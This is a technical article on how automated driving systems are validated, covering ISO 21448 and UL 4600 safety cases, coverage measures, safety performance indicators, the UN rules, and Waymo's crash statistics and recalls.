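Redundancy can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If a camera and a radar each miss one object in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. Engineers then only have to demonstrate the one-in-1,000 rate for each sensor. But heavy snow may blind both at once, and if the sensors share a weakness that nobody knows about, the calculation would be wrong and separate tests would not show it.

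Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten such approaches and found that each had unresolved gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. The supplier Continental funded the work and would save money with shorter tests, so the conclusion does not serve its interest.

Real driving remains indispensable, but the required distance may be too long to drive. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a related ISO specification for automated driving, suggested that a level 3 system needs about as much real-world driving as current level 2 systems. Betschinske and colleagues object that the usual derivation would require a far longer, infeasible distance for a level 3 system. The suggested amount is therefore a judgement about what is reasonable, and engineers cannot present it as proof that the acceptance criterion is met.

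Clause 13 requires manufacturers to monitor the vehicles in the field after release and to check whether the estimate of residual risk was accurate. In the braking example, a thousand cars that each drive 60 km a day would cover the validation distance every day. Monitoring could quickly expose a wrong estimate, but customers would already be using the cars.

### Weak points in the calculation

Putze and colleagues found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour". It defines a triggering condition as something that contributes to hazardous behaviour, while in its diagrams, hazardous behaviour results from a triggering condition. This circularity affects the terms that depend on hazardous behaviour, including risk, acceptance criterion and SOTIF itself. In the braking example, if the car slowed gently and needlessly at kilometre 40,000, two test teams could disagree on whether to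 count it, and therefore on whether the car fails. Putze and colleagues propose defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard. This removes the circularity, but engineers still have to decide how hard the car must brake before the braking counts as hazardous behaviour.

They also question the standard for letting engineers drop a hazardous behaviour from further analysis if it is "controllable in general", without considering how often it occurs. Suppose the car slows gently for no reason every 1,000 km, and one in 10,000 such events injures someone because the driver behind is looking at a phone. Most people would call this behaviour controllable, but it would injure someone once per 10 million km, twice the tolerable rate in the example.

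Putze and colleagues identify three problems with the formula itself. Its probabilities leave out conditions they depend on. For instance, the chance of an injury depends on how hard the car braked, but P(S|C) does not account for braking. The formula also allows for only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. In the ice plate scenario, the ADS may follow too closely, or it may swerve badly when the ice falls. Both chains of events have to fit within one acceptance criterion, and if they share it equally, the tolerable rate for each is halved.

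The most serious problem is the assumption that the probabilities are known from field data and do not depend on the system. If reflections from other vehicles cause most of the unnecessary braking, it will happen mainly in dense traffic, and there may be a vehicle close behind in 30% of cases instead of 10%. The same clean 60,000 km would then support only a limit of one collision with injuries per 6.7 million km, which is worse than the human drivers' rate in the example.

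As a remedy, Putze and colleagues add up the risk over all known combinations of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E that can lead to a harm H:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T).

Each factor now includes all the conditions it depends on, and the manufacturer has to justify each value for its own system, which requires data from different sources. In the slides *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze (2023) rates test tracks and simulation as suitable for finding out how the ADS reacts to a triggering condition, and traffic data as suitable for estimating the chance that a hazardous event follows. She rates none of the three as a source for P(T), how often the triggering condition occurs. For example, recordings of positions and speeds do not show whether a lorry has ice on its roof.

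The inequality holds if harm arises only from combinations that engineers have identified. It gives an upper limit for the known part of the risk, and a complete limit would need another term for the unknown part. Estimates of unseen categories supply part of that term. In the earlier example with 50,000 recorded scenarios, a car would meet an unseen category about every 350 km. For these encounters to cause at most one injury per 20 million km, no more than one in about 58,000 could injure someone. The recordings cannot support that figure, because they don't show how the ADS behaves in those categories. Only driving with the ADS provides that evidence, so the manufacturer again needs the driving distances of clause 11.

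Putze and colleagues note that the binding requirements of ISO 21448 are few and abstract compared with those in aviation, and that none of its clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy requires anyone to quantify risk. A manufacturer can therefore comply by arguing qualitatively that unknown scenarios are under control.

### The missing coverage criterion

ISO 21448 requires a set of test scenarios to cover the scenarios in the ODD sufficiently, but gives no measure of sufficiency. Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, consider the standard impossible to apply in practice without one. They identify a further requirement, that testing should help make the set of hazardous scenarios as small as possible. They reviewed 150 articles and found no method that met both requirements. Combinatorial methods spread tests across the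 scenario space without regard to a particular system's weaknesses, while optimisation methods concentrate on those weaknesses and leave much of the space untested.

The proposal combines the two by applying t-wise coverage to the discrete elements and sampling the continuous values as described earlier. If a scenario is irrelevant, for example because no other vehicle comes into view, the software draws new values. The test set can also be made to match the whole scenario model's mix of simple and crowded scenes.

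Birkemeyer and Schaefer tested these methods on an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The scenario model allowed about 1.5 × 10^14 concrete scenarios, and the test sets contained 7 or 80 of them. They planted one artificial error in each of 62 copies of the software and counted how many copies each set exposed. The sets of 80 with pairwise coverage exposed more of the errors than the sets of 7 that covered only single elements. Purely random sets of the same size had similar median scores, but their results varied more. Sampling the continuous values helped the small sets but made little difference to the median for the large ones.

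An earlier experiment by Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues, in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, showed a clearer benefit. In tests on 50 faulty versions of a cruise control system, 30 scenarios with randomly sampled values found about as many faults as 80 with values fixed by experts. A set of 80 scenarios with values sampled from narrower ranges found significantly more.

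Birkemeyer and Schaefer conclude that combined methods produce test sets that comply with both requirements, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. Planted software errors are faults of the kind ISO 26262 covers, whereas ISO 21448 concerns software that works as specified but is still unsafe in some conditions. A test set that finds most of the planted errors may contain no scenario with an unusual triggering condition. The scenario model is also made up of elements that engineers have listed, so full pairwise coverage of it is evidence about known scenarios and belongs under clause 10.

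The standard is being revised. *Road vehicles*, from the German standards body DIN, gives 14 October 2025 as the project's start date, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* lists the second edition as being at the working-draft stage since 3 July 2026. The new edition's registered scope repeats the 2022 wording, so it is unclear whether the edition will define sufficient coverage or correct the formula.

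## How UL 4600 builds coverage into a safety case

UL 4600 has no formula for sufficient coverage either. It requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment, in this case the vehicle's ODD. The developer must support each step of the argument with evidence and keep checking the reasoning after release. The method is older than automated driving. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces it to British rules from 1989 that required the chemical industry to explain in writing how it controlled the hazards of its sites.

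### A safety case about pedestrians

A safety case consists of claims about the system, arguments for believing them, and evidence such as test results. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*, Koopman (2021) gives the example of a claim that the system avoids pedestrians. The argument is that it detects them and manoeuvres to avoid them. No single test could establish this, so Koopman divides it into three sub-claims, each needing its own evidence. The table adds invented evidence for an ODD of city streets with a 50 km/h limit, by day and night, without snow.

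| Sub-claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS detects pedestrians | It detected all 20,000 pedestrians in a labelled test set | Whether the set includes wheelchair users or people carrying large objects |
| It manoeuvres around detected pedestrians | 5,000 simulated runs and 200 track runs without contact | Whether real pedestrians move like the simulated ones |
| It stops if it cannot manoeuvre | Braking tests on dry and wet roads | Whether it also stops in time on wet leaves |

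By the zero-failure bound, the 20,000 detections support a miss rate below 0.015% with 95% confidence, provided that the test set resembles the pedestrians in the ODD. In a safety case, this condition is a further claim that needs its own evidence. The developer could support it with tag-based coverage of the test set, or with a Good-Turing estimate of how many pedestrians belong to kinds that the set lacks. The coverage measures therefore serve to justify extending the result from the tested cases to the whole ODD.

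Writing the argument down can also reveal a missing step that more evidence for the existing sub-claims would not. All three sub-claims concern a pedestrian whom the car can already see, but a child behind a parked van becomes visible only when stepping out. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes firmly needs about 21 m to stop from 50 km/h and 9 m from 30 km/h. The developer therefore needs a fourth sub-claim, that the ADS slows down where someone could be hidden.

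### What the standard requires and leaves open

UL, a non-profit American standards organisation formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, issued UL 4600 in April 2020. The third edition, from March 2023, added lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute still listed that edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent.

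The safety case has to cover everything that materially affects safety, including maintenance, roadside infrastructure and cloud services. A developer can reuse work done under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. UL 4600 applies to driving without human supervision, so it doesn't cover whether a driver or remote operator can take over safely.

UL 4600 does not set a numerical pass mark or a test method. It also does not cover how much risk society should accept, or other legal and ethical questions (UL, 2023). A regulator or the developer must therefore set the acceptance criterion, and two developers could follow the standard with different criteria.

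Developers can also choose how to measure coverage. They can use t-wise coverage for combinations of weather and light, and exposure-weighted coverage for the gaps between vehicles in cut-ins. This is sensible because no single measure suits both claims. But an authority cannot rank two safety cases by a common score, and has to judge whether each developer chose a suitable measure and a high enough value.

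### Lists of prompts

The standard guards against omissions mainly with long lists of prompts, which are topics and hazards that a developer might overlook. Some topics are mandatory, and the developer must justify omitting any of the others. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in a presentation with contributions from Koopman, sum up the lists with the question "Did you think of that?" and group departures from normal conditions under four headings. The questions in the last column are illustrations for the pedestrian example.

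| Group | Examples | A question for the pedestrian safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Deployment, operation, incidents, maintenance | Does the camera still detect people after a workshop has replaced the windscreen? |
| Infrastructure | Vehicle, roads, data networks, cloud computing | What happens if the map update with a new crossing does not arrive? |
| Road users | Pedestrians, light mobility, emergency responders | Does the ADS recognise a firefighter crouching beside a hose? |
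| Environment | ODD violations | Can the ADS detect people if snow begins during the trip? |

The six-layer PEGASUS model describes the scene around the car, so it would help an engineer think of the crossing and the snow, but it has no layer for a badly fitted windscreen. UL 4600 includes the workshop because a mistake there can make the claim about detection false, even if the ADS passed every test before the repair.

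UL 4600 allows for disorderly ODDs. One of its examples is a car that has to park in an open farm field among cows and hay bales, with no lane markings and nobody directing traffic. Another is a street at a fire scene, with hoses on the ground, broken traffic lights and injured people trying to call a vehicle. Both are in scope unless the developer explicitly excludes them from the ODD. If a prompt mentions such a situation, the developer must deal with it, but the car does not have to offer full service there. The developer can exclude the field, for example, provided the exclusion is itself safe.

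### Leaving the ODD

Excluding a condition is safe only if the car avoids it or can cope when it arises anyway. UL illustrates these two cases with unpaved roads and snow. Maps and geofencing, which confines the car to approved roads, can keep it off unpaved roads, but the developer must still explain how the system quickly identifies a street that has temporarily lost its markings during repaving.

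Snow is harder to exclude because it can begin during a trip. In UL's example, the developer argues that the car can stop safely in its lane, and that unforecast snow is rare enough where the car is deployed that the extra risk from these stops is acceptable. The second claim depends on how often the car meets such snow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trips average 10 km, unforecast snow interrupts one trip in 5,000, and one in 10,000 of the resulting stops injures someone. One million trips would then include 200 stops, which would cause 0.02 injuries on average, or one per 500 million km. If the developer tolerates one injury per 20 million km, these stops account for 4% of the tolerable risk.

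In a mountain town where snow interrupts one trip in 100, the same car would injure someone once per 10 million km, twice the tolerable rate. The argument no longer holds, even though the ODD description and the software have not changed. A developer who moves the fleet therefore has to check every exclusion that depends on how rare a condition was in the old location.

### Doubts about the evidence itself

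The standard also requires developers to consider that their evidence may be wrong. The causes it lists include incomplete or biased test data, inaccurate simulation models, defects in engineering tools, and changes in the ODD after release, such as new types of objects and behaviour. For example, a test set from 2018 may have no electric scooters, although they later became common on the same streets.

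These requirements make some unknowns easier to find, but a developer still cannot list the rest. Wagner and Carlan propose releasing vehicles on the basis of a "positive trust balance", a term that Koopman also uses. The developer combines rigorous engineering, practicable testing, a strong safety culture and feedback from the road to give people grounds to expect low risk before there is enough driving to prove it. This approach leaves the approval trap in place, and the public bears some of the remaining uncertainty. For that reason, Wagner and Carlan reject the argument that standards at release can be low because later updates will repair the faults.

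### Safety performance indicators

Developers can use feedback from the road to correct a safety case only if they have decided in advance what would count against it. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. According to Wagner and Carlan, evidence is meant to support a claim, while an SPI is meant to detect situations in which the claim might be false.

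Koopman's examples include how often a car enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian. The following calculation applies this indicator to an invented fleet of 100 cars that each drive 1,000 km a week:

1. **Attach an indicator to a claim.** The claim is that the ADS leaves pedestrians enough room. The indicator is the number of close passes, in which a car passes within 1 m of a pedestrian at more than 20 km/h.
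2. **Set a threshold.** The developer tolerates one pedestrian injury per 20 million km and assumes that one close pass in 2,000 causes an injury. The tolerable rate is then one close pass per 10,000 km, or ten a week for the fleet. Weekly counts vary by chance. At exactly the tolerable rate, the fleet would have 18 or more in about 1.4% of weeks, so the developer sets the alarm at 18.
3. **Detect a breach.** One week, the fleet records 21 close passes.
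4. **Find the cause.** Engineers review the recordings and find that 14 of the 21 involved children on scooters near two schools. The prediction software had expected the children to move at walking speed.
5. **Revise the system and the argument.** The developer keeps the cars away from both schools at the start and end of the school day, adds scooters to the scenario categories, and retrains the software. The safety case gains a sub-claim that the ADS predicts how people on scooters move, with its own tests and its own SPI.

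The fleet has to drive about 300,000 km without a close pass involving a scooter to show with 95% confidence that such passes now occur less than once per 100,000 km. That takes three weeks, but the record counts as evidence only if the cars have returned to the schools, because a clean record from other streets would not show that the new software works.

Close passes are a leading indicator, meaning they can warn of harm before it happens, while injuries are a lagging indicator because they measure the harm itself. At the tolerable rate, this fleet would injure a pedestrian once every 200 weeks, so the developer could not tell from a year or two of injury data whether the risk had doubled. If the rate of close passes doubled to 20 a week, the alarm would have a 70% chance of going off each week.

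The faster warning depends on the assumption that one close pass in 2,000 causes an injury. Wagner and Carlan recommend comparing leading indicators' predictions with later outcomes, but at ten close passes a week, the fleet would take about four years to reach one expected injury. The ratio could therefore be tested only with a large fleet.

The indicator also misses some close passes if it relies on the car's own perception. An ADS that fails to detect a pedestrian and drives past at 50 cm records no close pass, so an ADS whose detection got worse could appear to improve. The developer needs a separate check, such as people reviewing a random sample of the video. Koopman also lists missed detections and failures that affect several sensors at once as SPIs.

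Every SPI should be within its threshold when the vehicles enter service, but Wagner and Carlan note that confidence is low at that stage because there is little data. They add that a breach after release may require the developer to ground the fleet until engineers know the cause. Each SPI therefore needs a prepared response, since detecting a breach only shows that the safety case is wrong.

### Objections and replies

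Arguments in safety cases are usually inductive, as Wagner and Carlan acknowledge, so the conclusion can be false even when all the premises are true. For example, an ADS that detected all 20,000 pedestrians in a representative test set may still miss someone in a mascot costume.

This limit applies to every method described so far, including VVM's, which has a formal proof. The objection is a good reason not to call a safety case a proof, but not a reason to prefer another kind of evidence. A safety case at least records its premises, so engineers can check them separately when traffic changes.

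The developer's incentives are a bigger problem. The company that writes the safety case wants to release the vehicle, and it chooses the tests. Its engineers can collect thousands of results that support a claim without looking for conditions in which the claim is false. Wagner and Carlan report that regulators often receive "incomplete and optimistic views of risk". They work for Edge Case Research, which supports developers of autonomous vehicles, so they have a stake in the method but also direct experience of its use.

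Independent assessment is one remedy, and UL 4600 defines a process for it. An outside assessor can ask which tests failed, who selected the test set, and whether the engineers changed a threshold after seeing the results. Because the standard sets no pass mark, two competent assessors could still disagree about whether the evidence is enough. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes making this judgement more systematic by having assessors evaluate how well the evidence supports each claim before they judge the case as a whole.

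Engineers can also record their doubts next to the claims. Beside "the ADS detects pedestrians", they might write "it may miss people under umbrellas" and name the test that would settle the question. The doubt stays in the document until somebody answers it, so an assessor can see which ones remain open. This discourages selective use of evidence, but only for doubts that someone is willing to write down. SPIs depend less on candor because the developer fixes the threshold in advance and the data come from the vehicles.

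A checklist cannot prove completeness, because a developer can answer every prompt and still miss a hazard the list omits. UL acknowledges this by calling its lists non-exhaustive and expecting design teams to add to them. It describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

Field feedback can extend the lists, as it did with the scooters in the example. But each leading SPI is tied to a claim somebody made, so a hazard nobody considered has no leading SPI. It may first appear in a lagging indicator such as crashes, which records harm whatever its cause, so the correction often comes after someone has been hurt.

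### Two other ways to limit the argument

ISO 34502, a standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, has a narrower test: whether the ADS avoids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Only foreseeable scenarios belong in the test set, and only preventable collisions count as failures. Under this standard, a collision in the unavoidable motorcycle cut-in, which PEGASUS left open how to score, doesn't count against the ADS because it is foreseeable but not preventable.

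The test makes it clearer what coverage is measured against, because engineers can derive parameter ranges from traffic data and stop where values become too rare to be reasonably foreseeable. Someone still has to choose that limit, and if it excludes one cut-in in a million, a large fleet will regularly encounter the excluded cut-ins. The test also does not address unforeseen scenarios, for which UL 4600 requires at least an argument and a monitoring plan.

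The other document is ISO/TS 5083, whose draft suggested the amount of real-world driving for level 3 systems. It was published on 31 May 2025, according to BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025). It offers guidance on levels 3 and 4, from design through testing to monitoring after release. BSI says it exempts systems that were already in operation or development by then, so it will take time to affect the vehicles on the road.

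*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) recommends using UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 together. UL 4600 structures the argument and extends it to infrastructure and company processes. ISO/TS 5083 adds system-level design principles, risk criteria and validation metrics. In the pedestrian example, a developer could take the claims and prompts from UL 4600 and use ISO/TS 5083 to plan tests that support the claims.

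### Safety cases in the UN rules

Vehicle approval needs an authority that can check the developer's argument. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a French transport ministry document, describes the UN's assessment framework as a combination of an audit, simulation, track tests and tests in real traffic. The framework resembles PEGASUS, except that auditors examine the manufacturer as well as the vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already took a similar approach for fully automated vehicles, supplementing tests with documents showing that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios.

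On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules for ADS. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains the difference. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, including Japan and the members of the European Union, and these countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada, where it becomes binding only through national law. Each country in that group is next expected to start adopting all or part of the rules, or to tell the forum why it cannot, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency.

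Both sets require a safety management system (the manufacturer's organised process for controlling risk) and a safety case showing that the ADS is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". According to a report of the forum's March session in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these two elements and on monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The UN's approach is thus close to that of UL 4600, but the authority has more power than a private assessor. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, notes that authorities could require demonstrations, audits or additional tests when they doubt the evidence.

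Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early October 2026. In a notification dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the agreement's member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object.

The first version of the rules does not address a taxonomy for the ODD, which leaves an important part of the coverage argument open. The list of future work that GlobalAutoRegs published in May includes this taxonomy and better requirements for the safety case. Without common terms, one manufacturer might declare "light rain" and another "up to 2.5 mm of rain per hour", and the authority would have to work out whether the two ODDs are the same before comparing the tests. The attributes in ISO 34503 could supply such terms. A draft guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, explains how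 to define an ODD and structure a safety case but adds no obligations. The UN working group will discuss the safety-case provisions again in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

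## What road deployment showed about the coverage arguments

The UN rules measure an ADS against a competent and careful human driver. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven far enough with nobody at the wheel to be compared with ordinary human drivers. By the end of June 2026, it had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five American urban areas. More than a third of those miles date from the first half of that year, judging by the December 2025 total in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but they failed repeatedly in situations that most engineers would put on a list of driving conditions, such as roadworks and stopped school buses.

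### Crashes compared with human drivers

On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its crash counts with the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human rates come from police records and mileage data for the counties where its cars operate. Waymo weights these rates by where its cars drive within each county, and raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. The counts and intervals below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, using the Poisson model and treating the human rate as exact.

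| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These differences are too large to be chance, and without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the benchmark, however. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles (0.67 and 0.86 crashes per million miles), but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reductions are 90% and 65%. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it easier to beat than the UN's careful driver.

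Waymo produced this comparison itself. It has published peer-reviewed studies using the same approach, most recently covering 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current distance. Other researchers can check the crash counts because companies have to report crashes to NHTSA. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability claims instead of crash counts. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, but it didn't compare that rate with human drivers'.

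The improvement varies by crash type. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of 48%, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections. Rear-end crashes therefore make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the human ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash takes up a larger share whenever its rate falls by less than the total, even if it has become rarer. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the figures do not show how often another driver ran into a Waymo car. They do suggest that engineers should pay attention to the vehicle behind, which the scenario categories for the highD recordings mostly left out.

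Waymo says that it has driven too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo's distance would be just short of what the zero-failure bound requires, and a single death would make the result inconclusive. The fall in serious injuries is better evidence about deaths than the fall in minor ones, but the comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways, where speeds are higher and Waymo's mileage is still small.

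The comparison also pools many software versions, and it cannot register dangerous behaviour that happens not to end in a crash.

### School buses and a software update

American drivers must stop for a school bus that flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping or slowing for such buses and then driving on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account. A recall here is a formal notice of a safety defect, which Waymo remedies by updating the software in its own cars.

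The ADS already had a rule that it should not obstruct buses. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, it sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstacle to the bus, and the car moved off while children could still be crossing.

The ODD included the scenario, since the ADS had rules for school buses, and the traffic had not changed. The fault came from combining an old rule with a new prediction method, and scenario parameters describe the traffic, not the software. Even if tests of the previous release had fully covered those parameters, they would have given no protection unless Waymo repeated them on the new release. The recall report does not specify which tests Waymo ran. They may have omitted the scenario, or they may have ended once the car had stopped, in which case the pass criterion was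 wrong.

Field monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. Engineers then noticed the events becoming more frequent, found the cause in October, and updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. There had been 12 related citations but no collisions, so the fault does not appear in the crash comparison.

Waymo's vehicles kept illegally passing school buses after the update. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official, refers to 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented by late November. The district told NHTSA that five of them occurred that month, after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025). In December, Waymo tested its software with the district's buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani,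 2026) reports that the count had reached 24 by mid-January, with the latest violation on 12 January.

Part of the explanation may be how Waymo judged the update. It told Axios it believed the cars now performed better than human drivers in these scenarios. Many people pass school buses illegally, so a car can do better than human drivers and still break the law. An authority that expects every car to stop every time would judge the same tests by a stricter criterion. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

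### Roadworks on freeways

Waymo began offering driverless rides on freeways in November 2025. According to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, one of its engineering directors said at the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Roadworks are also a standard example for layer 3 of the PEGASUS model. Waymo therefore knew about freeway roadworks before its cars encountered them in service.

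NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events from the following spring. Six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into roadworks on 11 and 19 April. Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane on 18 May. Waymo says that in the May events the ADS either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard.

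These causes suggest different gaps in coverage. A failure to recognise roadworks suggests that the tests lacked closures that looked like these, while putting another hazard ahead of the roadworks suggests that the tests lacked scenarios combining the two. If engineers test roadworks and other hazards only separately, they can cover every single condition and never find out which one the ADS prioritises. Pairwise coverage would require at least one test with both, but that test would reveal the fault only if driving through the cones counted as a failure even when the ADS avoided the other hazard.

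Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, which violates the zero-failure bound's assumption that failures are independent. A fleet can drive for months without meeting a confusing closure and then fail seven times in a day.

Waymo stopped driving on freeways, updated its software and resumed on 25 June. The update improved the recognition of roadworks, changed the software's priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. But on 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from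 state freeways* gives these dates. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department noted that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May.

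As in Koopman's heavy-tail argument, the value of a repair depends on how many situations it covers. The summer update evidently did not cover all closures, since Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy. Until Waymo publishes the cause, nobody outside the company can tell whether the same weakness remained or a different one appeared.

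### Floods, hidden officers and a power cut

In some failures, the ADS detected the condition but responded wrongly. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio entered a flooded road and the water swept it into a creek. Another empty car had become stuck in high water in the city on 4 April, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

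A coverage measure that records only whether the tests included flooded roads would count this condition as covered. The restriction to faster roads suggests that the tests lacked the combination of deep water and high speed, or that they counted slowing down as a pass. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and restricted driving in bad weather, which narrows the ODD without requiring the ADS to handle floods better. In May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

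The order of events can matter as much as their combination. A second recall in November 2026 followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The Waymo car had followed the officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Together, the two November recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A test could combine the parameter values "officer directing traffic" and "view obstructed", but if the officer were hidden from the start, it would not show whether the ADS retains an earlier signal. Tests need to include the full sequence in which the officer gives a signal, is hidden and reappears.

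According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, Waymo's cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Waymo explained that month that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that the power cut caused a spike in these requests and a backlog. By this account, Waymo had already planned for dark traffic lights, and the trouble came from many cars asking for help at once. Ten-second scenarios with one automated car cannot include such a spike in requests.

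### Whether test methods find real faults

The recalls show what testing missed, but not how well the test methods find faults. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) assess methods by two criteria. An effective method finds defects quickly, cheaply and comprehensively. A valid method gives results that reflect the property it claims to test, so it neither rejects a good system nor accepts a bad one. They conclude that many methods fail one or both criteria.

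False rejections are common because some software searches for crashes without checking whether the ADS could have avoided them. Li, Sifakis and colleagues collected figures from earlier studies in which researchers examined who had caused the simulated accidents:

| Test method | Accidents found | Not attributable to the ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles start at random and keep a constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
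| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| Random starting positions in the CARLA simulator | 104 | 25 (24%) |

An engineer who counted these accidents as faults would greatly overestimate how many weaknesses the software had found. The opposite error occurs when a test is too easy. If a car can pass a green light without changing speed, the result is the same whether the ADS saw the light or ignored it.

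To avoid false rejections, Li, Sifakis and colleagues propose generating only scenarios that the ADS should be able to handle under its normal operating conditions, and testing the most difficult of them. However, they define normal conditions as roads without temporary construction sites where everyone obeys the rules. A test set based on this definition would have excluded the closures where Waymo's cars failed. Engineers therefore need separate tests for disorderly conditions, with pass criteria that account for the car's physical limits.

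Testing only the most difficult scenarios saves effort if an ADS that passes a critical test also passes less critical ones, a property Li, Sifakis and colleagues call rationality. A second property, determinacy, means that a car able to complete a manoeuvre from its starting point can also complete it from any point along the way. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most lacked these properties. For example, an ADS might brake correctly when a motorcycle cuts in at 10 m but swerve into another car when the gap is 20 m. The equivalence classes in PEGASUS depend on a similar assumption, since one test represents many others.

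The eight autopilots were not commercial systems, and commercial systems may behave more consistently. But the school-bus fault looks similar, because the cars managed the harder part of the task, stopping, but failed at the easier part, staying stopped. Li, Sifakis and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot give strong enough guarantees, and recommend designing autopilots to have both properties. Their evidence concerns accidents and manoeuvres in simulation, so it does not show which test method would have found the faults that led to the recalls.

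### From simulation to the road

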